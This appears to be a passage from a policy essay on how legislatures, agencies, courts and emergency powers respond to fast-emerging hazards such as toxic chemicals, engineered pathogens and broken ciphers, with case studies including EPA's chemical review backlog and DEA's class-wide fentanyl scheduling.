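The backlog grew even though notices of new chemicals fell from 450 in fiscal year 2017 to 200 in 2023. A 2016 law requires the agency to reach a decision on the risk of every new chemical, whereas it had previously done so for about one in five. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023 it received 666 valid notices and completed 476, which added 190 to the backlog. The next year it received 192 and completed 216. Capacity can therefore change in either direction, and a forecast that holds it fixed for decades is unreliable.

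This backlog mostly delays products and doesn't leave the public unprotected, because a company can't sell the chemical until the review is over. If chemicals were legal until banned, companies could sell the chemicals in all 427 cases while the reviews continued. Requiring permission first is a strong protection against hazards from ordinary commerce, but not against someone who makes a toxin in secret and never submits a notice.

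### Whether the gap is structural

*Law Proofing the Future* suggests that legislatures and agencies may be "structurally incapable" of catching up with technology. If the problem is structural, it should persist even when lawmakers agree and want to act. By that standard, most of the time needed to make a single law is not structural. Fixed waiting periods account for only about four months of the time it takes to make a major US rule, and Congress passed pandemic relief within weeks in 2020.

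"Structural" fits better when many hazards need separate laws. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviews 62 works on outdated laws. One point from this literature is that legislatures can address only a small fraction of possible issues in a session. Even legislators who agreed about everything would run out of time if enough hazards arrived. They could avoid this by writing broader statutes or letting agencies decide, so the limit is structural only if they insist on a new statute for each hazard.

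Salvador thinks the real problem is institutional rigidity, meaning that legal systems fail to notice and respond in time when a rule no longer fits. Of the 62 works, 50 date from 2000 or later. This shows that academic interest in the problem is growing, but not that laws now become outdated faster.

### What existing law already covers

Some critics object that a new technology rarely arrives in a legal vacuum. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, criticises the image of a race between law and technology, because it treats each as a single thing with measurable progress. She separates four problems that new technology can cause:

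- a need for a new law
- uncertainty about how an old law applies
- an old law that covers too much or too little
- an old law whose justification has disappeared

A rule is clearly missing only when a new law is needed, but an old law that covers too little can leave people just as exposed. For example, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 already makes it a crime to use a newly broken cipher to get into someone's computer. But it doesn't require banks to replace the cipher, so whether there is a gap depends on which rule is needed.

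*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that courts can deal with most harms from AI by applying existing law on negligence and defective products. Judges can apply a broad standard such as reasonable care to facts that no legislator foresaw, and lawsuits reveal how a technology fails. The paper accepts that new, systemic risks may call for narrow, temporary statutes.

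Liability works best for a toxic chemical sold by a company that victims can identify and that can pay for the damage. The prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to test the chemical before selling it. Liability protects poorly against an engineered pathogen, because its maker may be impossible to find and nobody could pay for a pandemic. Broken ciphers fall in between, because customers may be unable to sue the thief but might be able to sue a company that kept using a cipher it knew was broken.

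Courts can also be very slow. The 1986 computer crime law was aimed at hackers and at first covered mainly government systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The law also applied to anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which some courts took to include employees who broke their employer's rules on computer use. On that reading, checking personal email at work could be a crime. Lower courts disagreed for years, until the Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading in 2021. *Law Proofing the Future* uses this history to warn against laws about particular technologies, but the history is also a reason to doubt that courts will clarify the law quickly.

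Defenders of the pacing problem reply that a rule that covers a hazard today may stop covering it as technology changes, and that added procedure makes the rule difficult to update. In a case from Salvador's review, the US Secret Service seized a computer that ran an online bulletin board, then read and deleted emails stored on it. A court decided that this didn't violate the wiretapping laws, because they protected messages in transit and these were in storage. Someone looking only for missing rules would have overlooked this gap, since the wiretapping laws were still in force.

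This reply is strongest for rules that name particular chemicals or ciphers. A standard such as reasonable care stays useful longer, but it gives less guidance in advance, which is a serious drawback for a laboratory deciding how to contain a dangerous pathogen. The evidence that agencies can no longer update their rules is also mixed.

### Public funding and the choice of what to invent

Governments influence technology long before they regulate it. In The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm reject what the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative", pointing out that governments have spent years promoting AI. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Doezema and Frahm want the public to debate what governments should encourage, not only how to regulate the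 results.

This objection matters most for pathogens, because much academic biology depends on public grants. A funding agency can often require safety measures, or refuse to fund a dangerous experiment, without waiting for a new law. It has less influence over research that companies pay for, such as Anthropic's work on ciphers, and none over a criminal group. Funders also can't always tell which project will lead to a hazard.

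Technology Liberation Front's *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's view that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast people adopt new technologies. That may be true of phones, which people choose to buy, but it doesn't apply to pathogens or cyberattacks, whose victims don't choose them.

### The cost of acting too early

Early rules can do lasting damage. Dickinson and Frazier's best example is a California rule meant to make furniture less flammable. It effectively became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants, whose health costs people understood only later.

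Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for proof the "evidence dilemma". Technology Liberation Front compares regulation to an investment that a company can postpone. Rules are hard to reverse and their benefits are uncertain, so it may be worth waiting for more information.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much harm could happen in the meantime. Suppose a suspected hazard has a 20 percent chance of being real, and a needless rule would cost $30 million. Waiting two years would settle the question but allow $50 million of harm if the hazard is real. The expected cost is $24 million for acting now and $10 million for waiting, so waiting is better. If the hazard is a pathogen that could do $1 billion of harm in two years, the expected cost of waiting rises to $200 million. Waiting is therefore much easier to justify for a chemical with mild, reversible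 effects than for a pandemic pathogen.

Dickinson and Frazier suggest ways to make early laws easier to correct, such as a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, and a required review of whether the law has worked. They doubt that US legislators will use these tools, because the political rewards go to visible action.

Sunset clauses would also add to the backlog. If 40 laws on hazards each expired after five years, the legislature would face eight renewals a year on top of any new hazards. The renewals alone would be twice what the legislature in the earlier example could handle. Some protections would then lapse because lawmakers had run out of time, even if everyone still supported them.

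### Faster defences

AI can also speed up work on defences, which may protect people long before a law takes effect. If lawmaking takes 44 months but engineers can replace a broken cipher everywhere in 12, the danger lasts at most 12 months. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, policy should push resources towards safer research and a more resilient society, or towards wider use of existing AI. A government could apply the same idea to other hazards by paying for defences as soon as it learns of a threat.

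Faster defences matter most for ciphers and other software. After Claude found an attack on the HAWK signature scheme, its designers withdrew it without a law requiring them to. Replacing a cipher already in use takes longer, because people have to update every system that relies on it. For a pathogen, AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Antidotes and detectors for a toxic chemical would face similar delays.

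Some defences also depend on the law. If half of all banks replaced a broken cipher within a year and the other half waited until a rule required it, the second group's customers would still be exposed for the full 44 months.

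## Delegating fast-moving technical rules to expert agencies

A legislature that can't pass a new statute for every hazard can delegate, by passing one statute that gives an agency the power to make the rules. The statute sets the aim and limits of that power, while the agency fills in the technical content, such as which chemicals the rules cover, and updates it as the science changes. To cover a new chemical, the agency only has to show that the chemical meets the test in the statute. A US bill on synthetic DNA, for example, would leave the technical rules to the Commerce Department.

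Delegation alone doesn't make lawmaking fast. US agencies issue ordinary rules under delegated power, and these took about four years on average in GAO's 16 case studies. An agency's speed depends largely on how many steps the statute requires before it can act.

### Temporary drug scheduling

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists called schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. Before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can permanently add a drug to a schedule, the health department has to evaluate it on eight factors. If the department recommends against control, the DEA can't add the drug.

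In 1984 Congress created a faster way to control drugs that pose an "imminent hazard to the public safety". DEA needs to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and pattern of abuse, its extent, and the risk to public health. It must notify the health department, publish a notice and wait at least 30 days. It can then put the drug in Schedule I for two years, and for a third year if it has begun work on permanent control. According to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017), these orders need neither a public comment period nor White House review.

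Starting in 2015, DEA used this power against chemical relatives of fentanyl, an opioid painkiller about 100 times as potent as morphine. Foreign manufacturers responded by altering the molecule and shipping versions not yet on the list. By February 2018, DEA had issued eight temporary orders covering 17 substances. Listing them faster would not have solved the problem, because a manufacturer with the next version ready can switch to it the day the agency lists the current one.

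DEA therefore listed a whole class. The new order covered any substance not already controlled that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change. The class includes thousands of compounds, many of which nobody has made.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2017 | DEA notifies the health department |
| 29 November 2017 | The department replies that it has no objection |
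| 29 December 2017 | DEA publishes its notice |
| 6 February 2018 | DEA publishes the order, which takes effect the same day |
| 6 February 2020 | Congress extends the order on the day it would have expired |
| 15 March 2025 | Congress extends it for the last time, to 30 September |
| 16 July 2025 | A statute makes control of the class permanent |

DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) gives the early dates, and U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) gives the last. DEA took three months from the first letter to the day the order took effect, about a sixteenth of GAO's average of four years. But DEA had been listing these drugs one at a time for about two years before the letter, so most of the delay came before the first formal step.

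The order made an existing ban easier to enforce. A 1986 law on substances similar to controlled drugs already made it illegal to sell the unlisted drugs for people to take, but prosecutors had to prove the similarity in every case, and juries could reach different conclusions about the same substance.

Making the order permanent took more than seven years. The health department would have had to evaluate the entire class, and nobody knew the effects of many of the compounds in it. By March 2021 the department hadn't finished the evaluation and wasn't certain that anyone could. Congress had to extend the order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). The extensions averaged less than seven months each.

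### Whether the fentanyl order worked

GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) found that law enforcement reports of fentanyl relatives not listed by name fell 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016–2017 to 787 in 2018–2019. Much of this drop probably comes from how GAO counted. The later figure excludes 5,065 reports of 11 of these drugs, which DEA had listed by name shortly before the class order. Including them brings the later figure to 5,852, a drop of only 17 percent. GAO didn't try to determine the cause, and China's controls on the same kind of drugs, which began in May 2019, may also have contributed.

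The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, argued that the order had failed to reduce deaths or trafficking. Deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 20,000 in the year to January 2017 to more than 50,000 in the year to July 2020. But these totals are a poor test of the order because they include deaths from fentanyl itself, which was already controlled. Fentanyl analogues were detected in only about a fifth of opioid deaths in late 2018.

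The small number of new versions is a better sign. DEA (2025) reports that by November 2024 it knew of 38 new substances that fit the definition, most of them from isolated reports. The order may have deterred manufacturers, or they may have found ordinary fentanyl more profitable.

Critics also objected to the order's effect on defendants. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that a substance acted like fentanyl, so a court could convict someone over a harmless one. A letter in Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) warned of more pretrial detention, mass incarceration and racial disparities. Federal prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the order by December 2020, so both the harm to defendants and the direct benefit to prosecutors were probably small up to then.

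Scientists complained instead about how long it takes to get approval for their research. Officials and research groups told GAO that the whole process for a Schedule I drug, which includes state and university approval, can take more than a year. The median federal review took about two months, and DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class. The delays slow the research that would show which compounds are harmless or medically useful.

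### Designing the power

A broad mandate covers hazards that legislators didn't foresee, while a narrow one gives people more warning of what the agency may do and is easier to defend in court. Coverage also depends on how the statute defines the hazard. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the fentanyl definition, which is based on chemical structure, may include inactive compounds and leaves out dangerous opioids with a different structure. A 2019 bill would instead have covered every drug that activates the same receptor as morphine. That would have included opioids with entirely new structures, but someone would have had to test a compound to find out whether the law covered it.

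**The power to amend lists** suits hazards that arrive one after another and fall under the same basic policy. In November 2021 the US health department added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 to its list of restricted pathogens, and the change took effect immediately. The statute behind the list also requires officials to review it at least every two years, which gives them a reason to look for missing entries before an accident occurs.

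Removing an entry should also be reasonably quick. The DEA controlled thousands of fentanyl-related substances in three months, but removing one requires the full eight-factor evaluation or an act of Congress. In 2019 a group of federal agencies recommended an easier way to remove harmless compounds. Congress left that recommendation out of the 2025 act, although the act did simplify research approval.

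**Sunset clauses.** The two-year limit on DEA's order forced Congress to examine a severe measure that had skipped public comment. Congress asked for GAO's study in the same law that first extended the order. But Congress then had to keep voting to stop the controls from lapsing. A legislature could instead require a review and a vote but keep the rule in force until legislators vote to end it. That protects the public better against a serious hazard, but a bad rule might survive because nobody finds time to repeal it.

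Deadlines help when an agency would otherwise put off a rule, especially if missing one has an automatic consequence. Under a 1984 US law on hazardous waste, companies would lose the right to dispose of listed wastes on land unless EPA set treatment standards by fixed dates, so the industry had a reason to want the standards finished. A deadline that is too short may produce a weak rule that later fails in court.

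### EU delegated acts

In the EU, the Parliament and the Council usually have two months to object to a delegated act before it takes effect, and either can extend this by two more. An objection in the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not only of those who vote.

Under the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, with a possible three-month extension. The Commission can use such acts to change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. It could therefore update an outdated threshold within months, provided it noticed the problem and wanted to act. The power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

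The Parliament can end the wait early for routine changes. The European Parliament's *Minutes of the Sitting of 16 June 2025* (2026) record a committee's recommendation not to object to a Commission regulation on farm subsidy plans, adopted on 21 May. The recommendation would count as approved unless a political group or enough members objected within 24 hours. A contested rule would probably use the full period.

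The closest comparison with the fentanyl order is the EU's procedure for new drugs. Since 2018 the Commission has been able to add a drug to the EU-wide definition by delegated act. After the objection period, member states have up to six months to change their national laws, so the drug may remain legal in some countries for eight months after the Commission acts, or ten if the Parliament or the Council takes extra time. The DEA's order applied across the United States on the day it was published. But an EU drug listing doesn't expire after two years, so legislators don't have to vote to renew it.

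### What US courts allow

Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to stretch old statutes to new problems, but Congress can still delegate broadly if it does so clearly.

In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA couldn't use a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Court said that an agency claiming power over a question of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. A ban on one obscure toxin would probably not raise such a question. But if an agency used a general consumer protection law to make every bank and hospital replace its ciphers, opponents would have a much stronger case. If they won, Congress would have to pass a new statute before the agency could require the change.

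Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) ended a forty-year-old practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency that relies on vague wording is therefore more likely to lose in court, and its lawyers may spend longer preparing a rule. The decision could also make some rules last longer, since a new administration can't as easily adopt the opposite reading. Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by expressly authorising an agency to define a term or maintain a list.

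The challengers in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) wanted the Court to go further and limit how much power Congress may delegate. The Court voted six to three to uphold a statute that lets the Federal Communications Commission set the fees phone companies pay towards service for poor and rural customers. The Court held that Congress had given the commission enough guidance on whom the money should help and what it should pay for. It had already upheld DEA's temporary scheduling power in Touby v. United States (1991). So a new statute with a clear purpose and limits would probably survive this kind of challenge.

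The 2026 decision concerns who controls the agency. On 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although Congress had allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to affect dozens of similar commissions, though not the Federal Reserve, whose governors the Court protected in a separate ruling that day.

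Presidential control could speed up a commission's rules or stop them. A president can now replace commissioners who stall a wanted rule on a new hazard or support an unwanted one. White House involvement can also add a step, since a February 2025 executive order extended the review of other agencies' significant rules to independent commissions, which had long been exempt. Two reviews of 90 days each would add six months to a process that took the Securities and Exchange Commission just over a year on average in GAO's sample. The ruling matters less for drugs and most industrial chemicals, because DEA and EPA already answered to the president.

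Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow a commission or leave it unable to act. Congress may also become more reluctant to delegate. Taking a power back requires a new statute, which a president who wants to keep the power would probably veto.

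### Missed deadlines and other failures

Agencies often miss the deadlines that Congress sets. The law firm Davis Polk tracked the rules that the Dodd-Frank Act required after the financial crisis. By July 2013 the deadlines for 279 of them had passed, and agencies had finished 107, or 38 percent, some of which may also have been late. But Dodd-Frank gave a few agencies hundreds of rules to write at once, so its deadlines were unusually hard to meet.

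EPA's backlog of new chemicals is a closer match for a technical hazard. By the American Chemistry Council's count, most of the chemicals under review had waited more than a year, despite the 90-day deadline. This count exaggerates how often reviews run late, because chemicals that EPA clears quickly drop out of it while slow cases remain. Still, a legal deadline clearly hasn't been enough to keep reviews on time. DEA had no deadline for its fentanyl order and finished it in three months, largely because it wanted the order and needed little outside help.

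An agency that is willing to act can still fail if it lacks experts. Many of the people who understand a new chemical best work for the companies that make it, and an agency that relies on them may come to share their view of what is practical. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that regulation tends to favour established companies, because each has a lot to gain from shaping a rule while each member of the public loses little. This danger was slight in the fentanyl case, because illegal manufacturers don't lobby regulators, but it would be greater for a profitable industrial chemical. The article also warns that agencies avoid slow rulemaking by issuing informal guidance. Guidance may be quicker, but companies can ignore it if no binding rule supports it.

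Courts can undo years of an agency's work. In 1989, after about ten years of preparation, EPA banned most uses of asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes cancer. In 1991 a court struck down most of the ban, partly because EPA hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate option, as the statute required. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in use. EPA had the power to act on toxic chemicals throughout, but the statute made that power very hard to use.

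A new administration can also reverse a rule. In 2015, EPA adopted the power plant plan at issue in West Virginia v. EPA. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the next administration repealed it in 2019, so it never took effect.

### When delegation shortens the gap

Delegation works best when legislators have already agreed on the policy and only technical questions remain. If a statute bans nerve agents and lets an agency list their ingredients, adding one more ingredient could take a few months. The statute has to be in force before the hazard appears, and the agency needs enough staff to notice and evaluate it. It also helps if the legal test relies on evidence that is available early. The DEA could show a pattern of deaths and trafficking in weeks, but nobody could fully evaluate thousands of unknown compounds.

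A definition that covers a whole class is especially valuable if AI makes new variants easier to design, because the agency doesn't have to write a new rule for each one. It will also cover some harmless substances, so the statute should include a quick way to exempt them.

If legislators delegate because they can't agree, they mostly move the dispute to the agency, the White House and the courts. Suppose they tell an agency to protect the financial system from broken ciphers but don't settle whether banks or taxpayers will pay for the replacements. The agency may write a technical standard quickly, then spend years fighting over the cost. In that case, delegation produces a first draft sooner, but not necessarily a binding rule.

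## Emergency powers and crisis legislation

After a disaster, US officials and lawmakers can act much faster than the average times for bills and rules suggest. Congress can pass a statute within days. The president or the health secretary can declare an emergency, which unlocks powers that Congress granted earlier. An agency can issue a binding rule first and ask for comments afterwards.

| Route | Legal trigger | Main checks |
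|---|---|---|
| Crisis statute | None, only enough votes | Both chambers, the veto, the courts, any expiry date |
| Declared emergency | An official declares that an emergency exists | Expiry unless renewed, a vote to end it, the courts |
| Rule without prior comment | The agency finds "good cause", or another exception applies | The courts, Congress's power to overturn the rule |

### Statutes passed in days

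Most bills wait for agreement or floor time, and a crisis can supply both. The Senate voted 98 to 1 for the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. It voted 96 to 0 for the CARES Act, which provided about $2 trillion in COVID-19 relief.

| | PATRIOT Act | CARES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the crisis | 11 September 2001 (attacks) | 31 January 2020 (public health emergency) |
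| First bill introduced | 2 October 2001 | 19 March 2020 |
| President signs | 26 October 2001 | 27 March 2020 |
| First bill to signature | 24 days | 8 days |
| Start of the crisis to signature | 45 days | 56 days |

The official record is misleading about how long both laws took to pass. The final version of the PATRIOT Act got its own bill number only three days before President Bush signed it, but much of its text came from bills introduced earlier that month. The Senate put the CARES Act into an unrelated House bill from January 2019, so the record shows it taking fourteen months.

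Later reviews found serious problems with two uses of the PATRIOT Act. The Act made it easier for the FBI to use national security letters, which demand records from phone companies and banks without a judge's approval. The FBI made about 8,500 such requests in 2000 and 56,000 in 2004. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 77 case files and, in 17 of them, found possible violations that the FBI had missed. The government also used the Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 an independent oversight board concluded that this programme had no sound legal basis. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

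The CARES Act created the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave businesses forgivable loans to keep paying their staff and let them certify their own eligibility. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated that this programme and a related one had paid out more than $200 billion to potentially fraudulent applicants. The agency put likely fraud at $36 billion. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23 to 34 percent of the programme's money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

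Haste doesn't explain all of this. The phone records programme relied on a secret interpretation of the PATRIOT Act that officials adopted years after the law passed, so a longer debate in 2001 might not have prevented the programme. Slower relief in 2020 would have reached some businesses after they had closed. Autor and colleagues noted that other rich countries targeted their aid better because they already had systems for tracking workers' hours. Preparation might therefore have helped more than a few extra weeks of debate.

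Congress planned to revisit the PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The provision behind the phone records programme didn't expire until 2020, five years after Congress had ended the programme.

### Declared emergencies

The US Constitution gives the president no general emergency powers, so the president must usually rely on Congress for them, as Elsea, Sykes and Lampe (2020), in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*, explain. MACPAC's *Federal emergency authorities* lists three laws under which federal officials can declare an emergency:

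- **The Public Health Service Act** lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency.
- **The Stafford Act** lets the president declare an emergency or major disaster and send federal aid.
- **The National Emergencies Act** of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency, a term it doesn't define.

A declaration under the 1976 Act can make more than 130 powers in other statutes available to the president. One lets the government waive laws on dumping garbage at sea, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The president must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the powers to be used. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

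Congress can vote to end an emergency sooner, but the president can veto the resolution, which weakens this check. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020) describes deadlines meant to let a simple majority in each chamber reach a final vote. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The law itself, as printed in the House Manual, also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this requirement.

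The courts can be a stronger check when an official stretches an old power. During the pandemic, the Biden administration used a workplace safety law to require vaccination or regular testing at large employers, and extended a ban on evictions after Congress let it expire. The Supreme Court blocked both, as City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* recounts.

The same problem could arise with a broken cipher. A national emergency over malicious cyber activity has been in force since 2015. It lets the government freeze foreign hackers' assets, but it doesn't clearly let the president make American banks replace their ciphers.

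### How long US emergencies last

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, lists at least 44 emergencies that presidents had renewed and nobody had ended. The oldest, on Iranian government property, dates from November 1979, and 24 of the 44 were more than ten years old. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) put the total at 30 in February 2019.

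Most of these national emergencies are sanctions programmes. Of the 24 oldest, 22 rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block foreign property and transactions during a declared emergency. A president has to keep renewing the emergency to maintain these sanctions.

Emergencies over natural disasters and disease have ended sooner. The Hurricane Katrina emergency in 2005 lasted two months. Nobody renewed the 2009 declaration on H1N1 influenza, so it would have lapsed after a year. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, after three years. The main exception among sudden crises is the emergency President Bush declared three days after the September 2001 attacks. Every president since has extended it, most recently in September 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

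Presidents have also begun to declare emergencies without a sudden crisis. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts five declarations before 2019 that didn't involve the sanctions law, all in response to sudden events. She argues that the 2019 border declaration broke this pattern because nothing sudden had happened at the border. According to Lawfare, by 2026 Trump was on pace to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders outside the sanctions law as in an average presidential term this century.

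### Rules issued before public comment

An agency can skip the usual proposal and comment period if it finds, for good cause, that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." It must explain why in the published rule. With the same finding, it can also waive the 60-day delay before a major rule takes effect.

GAO's August 2026 study provides the most detailed recent evidence. Between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies published more than 27,000 rules, of which 1,177 were major. GAO reviewed 128 of the major rules, about 11 percent, which agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, which take effect first and may change after comments. The other 12 were direct final rules, and none drew an adverse comment.

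Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules, or 71 percent. They often gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Rules citing it | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary to the public interest | 75 | Emergencies and threats to safety |
| Impracticable | 53 | Deadlines and other time limits |
| Unnecessary | 13 | Technical corrections, or content already fixed by statute |

Agencies can use this exception without a disaster. In July 2021, four agencies used it for a rule on surprise medical bills, because the underlying statute would apply from January 2022 and insurers needed time to prepare. Agencies also cited other statutes for 53 of the interim final rules, and exceptions for categories such as grants and military affairs for 17. For some rules, they cited more than one of these grounds.

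Agencies issued between two and ten of these rules in a normal year, but 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Of the 128 total, 55 responded to COVID-19, and 41 of those cited good cause. Thirty of the 55 were for the Paycheck Protection Program, for which Congress had told the Small Business Administration to issue rules without first taking public comment. The agency released the first of them six days after the CARES Act became law.

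Speed reduced the amount of analysis. Only 18 of the 55 COVID-19 rules (33 percent) included information on expected costs and benefits, compared with 38 of 41 interim final rules (93 percent) from before the public health emergency.

Agencies requested comments afterwards on 115 of the 116 interim final rules, or 99 percent, and received some on 109. In GAO's earlier study of rules from 2003 to 2010, they had requested comments on only 63 percent of major rules issued without a proposal. But asking for comments doesn't oblige an agency to change anything. Agencies finalized 52 of the 116 rules, and in 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments. They never finalized the other 64, though some of those were probably pandemic rules that no longer mattered once the money had gone out.

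Following up also gives a rule some legal protection. Coghlan (2025) explains in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* that courts sometimes reject an agency's claim of good cause and may then strike down the rule. They are less likely to do so if the agency has since taken comments and issued a new final rule. GAO didn't judge whether the agencies' claims were justified.

The 11 percent figure is hard to compare with earlier ones. GAO found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. The newer study counted only rules that agencies labelled interim final or direct final, which may explain part of the drop.

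Agencies can also use the exception to notice and comment to remove protections quickly. In April 2025 President Trump directed them to use it, where the law allowed, to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, cites a finding by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31 percent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That isn't clearly an increase, since the share from 2003 to 2010 was 35 percent for major rules and 44 percent for others. But if agencies now use the exception more often for repeals, they could repeal a rule on a hazard as quickly as they can issue an emergency rule.

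### Emergency powers in other countries

About nine in ten national constitutions have emergency provisions, and governments use them often. At least 137 countries had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014 (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*). During the pandemic, half of the governments with such provisions used them (Bjørnskov, *State of Emergency*).

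There is little sign that these powers save lives. In natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, such as the power to suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. The link remains after allowing for the number of people affected, national income and the type of government, and the power to suspend rights accounts for most of it.

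The data don't prove that emergency powers cause deaths. The link was no stronger when a government declared an emergency, which would be surprising if using the powers caused the deaths. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may also have less accountable governments or weaker rescue services, and the statistics can only partly account for that. Most new hazards also call for much narrower powers, such as restricting the sale of a toxic chemical, so evidence about powers like censoring newspapers after a flood is a poor guide to their effects.

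Some governments break their own rules when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, classifies 115 of the 853 declarations in its dataset as unlawful, or about 13 percent. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and in autocracies than in democracies.

Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later. By then, its parliament had written versions of several of the powers into ordinary law, including house searches and restrictions on suspects' movements. Measuring only how long declarations last would miss powers that continue in this way.

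### Waiting for visible harm

All three routes usually depend on a visible crisis. In the invented cipher case, the law took effect seven years after the working attack and four years after the first known theft. If Congress had passed a crisis statute two months after the theft, the gap between the attack and the law would have fallen to a little over three years. Nearly all of that time would have come before the theft, when nobody was asking for a law.

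How much a fast response helps after that depends on how the harm grows. If a company sells a toxic chemical at a steady rate, a ban within weeks of the first poisonings could prevent most of the harm. Delay does much more damage with a pathogen. If infections double every five days, 100 cases become about 51,000 in the 45 days that the PATRIOT Act took to become law. Even then, signing a statute wouldn't immediately stop the spread.

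If the first event is a catastrophe, a crisis law can only help prevent the next one. This is the most serious objection to relying on emergency powers against engineered pathogens. It applies less to broken ciphers, where an early theft may be small enough to serve as a warning, although nobody can take back data that thieves have copied.

### Writing the trigger in advance

Legislators can reply that the law doesn't have to wait for harm. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president can declare an emergency under the Stafford Act when a threat is detected, such as before a hurricane makes landfall. The DEA can temporarily control a drug only if there is an imminent hazard, but Congress decided in advance what the agency could do about such a hazard.

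A statute could do the same for other hazards. For ciphers, the trigger might be a finding by the US standards agency that an attack on an approved cipher had become practical. Banks and hospitals would then have a year to replace it. For pathogens, the trigger might be a laboratory's report of a modified virus that spreads more easily between mammals, and the law would immediately limit who could hold or make it. Legislators could debate the drawbacks beforehand, and officials would only have to decide whether the trigger had occurred.

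Such triggers can't respond to an attack that its discoverer keeps secret, and legislators can only write them for kinds of hazard they can describe. A trigger based on what a technique can do, such as recovering keys from an approved cipher, will cover more unforeseen hazards than one that names a particular method.

Vague triggers would cover still more, but they are easier to abuse. Among 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that unlawful ones were more common in countries whose constitutions allowed emergencies on more grounds. This is only a correlation, but it supports having a separate, narrow trigger for each kind of hazard rather than a general power to act in a technological emergency.

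Legislators also have to decide when emergency measures end. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) calls for reform of US emergency powers. His proposals include short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by the courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act*, a bill in Congress, would also require Congress to approve national emergencies.

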